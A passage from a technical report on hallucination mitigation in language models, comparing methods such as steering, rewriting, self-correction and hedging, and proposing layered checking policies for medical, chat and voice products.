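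F1@K also treats all true claims as equal. A biography could score well by listing many minor dates while leaving out why the person is famous. *Beyond Precision* (2026) therefore collects facts from documents about the question and measures how well the answer covers the important ones. Marking a claim doesn't change it, so none of these measures can show the value of marking. Researchers have to test readers to find that out.

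### Delay, fluency, lost truths and visibility

The table compares the main methods by the resources they require and the information they provide. The entries are judgements based on the experiments in earlier sections, not results from a single test.

| Method | Delay | Fluency | True claims lost | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering when risk is high | Small | Usually good | Few if the gate is accurate | Nothing |
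| Stopping or deleting | Very small | Answer may break off or lose its logic | Many | "I don't know", or a gap |
| Checking and rewriting before display | From a fraction of a second to several seconds per sentence | Good if the system also rewrites what follows | Some, when the checker is wrong | Nothing, unless the system reports the change |
| Self-correction in the text | No wait before the text, but a longer answer | Interrupted | Some, when the model withdraws a true claim | The error and its repair |
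| Hedges and marks | Very small | Good, but many marks distract | None from the text, though readers may reject true claims | The doubt |
| Links and reasoning traces | Time for a search or for writing the trace | Unchanged | None from the text | Sources or steps to check |

No method is best on every measure. Rewriting before display best combines fluency and content, but it needs time and a reliable source. Marking false claims is quick and keeps all the content, but the claims stay in the text.

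### Layered policies for three products

A product can combine methods, with fast checks on all of the text and slower ones where an error would do more harm. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) recommends detection in several layers to balance speed, cost and accuracy. In its banking example, a system that extracts figures from documents sends uncertain ones to a person. The three policies below apply the same idea to text as the model writes it. They are inferred from the evidence and the threshold rule, and have not been tested.

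In a medical answer, general information can stream at once, but the system holds back any sentence that names a drug, dose or treatment until a checker has compared it with a medical guideline, because a patient could act on it immediately. If the guideline contradicts the sentence, the system replaces it and has the model rewrite the text that follows. If the guideline doesn't settle the question, the answer should state that plainly and refer the patient to a doctor or pharmacist. The system shouldn't silently delete such a sentence, because it might be a correct warning and the patient wouldn't know it was missing. Each checked sentence should link to the passage that supports it.

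In a general chat, most questions carry less risk and readers expect text at once, so the system can stream everything and run a probe on every token. It marks the few claims with the highest risk and looks those up in the background. Marking every claim above a low threshold would fill a long answer with false alarms, and readers would learn to ignore the marks. If a search shows that a claim is wrong, the model adds a visible correction that names the error, and the system corrects the stored conversation. Someone preparing a legal document could switch to a stricter mode that holds back each sentence until its check is complete.

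Someone listening to a voice assistant can't see marks or follow links, so the system has to check each sentence before speaking it. Short answers help, but an instruction to be brief can make a model less cautious. In Moon's experiment, one model trained to abstain answered only 1% of questions at a threshold of 0.75, but more than 93% when it was also told "Keep your reply to a few words". A voice product that asks for brevity should apply its threshold outside the model.

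When the risk is high and there is no time to search, the assistant can also give a less precise answer. Kalai and colleagues contrast a confident guess of "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn". In the Eiffel Tower example, "in the late 1880s" covers both "1887" and "1889", which together have a probability of 92%. The assistant could say that at once and send the listener's phone a link to the exact date.
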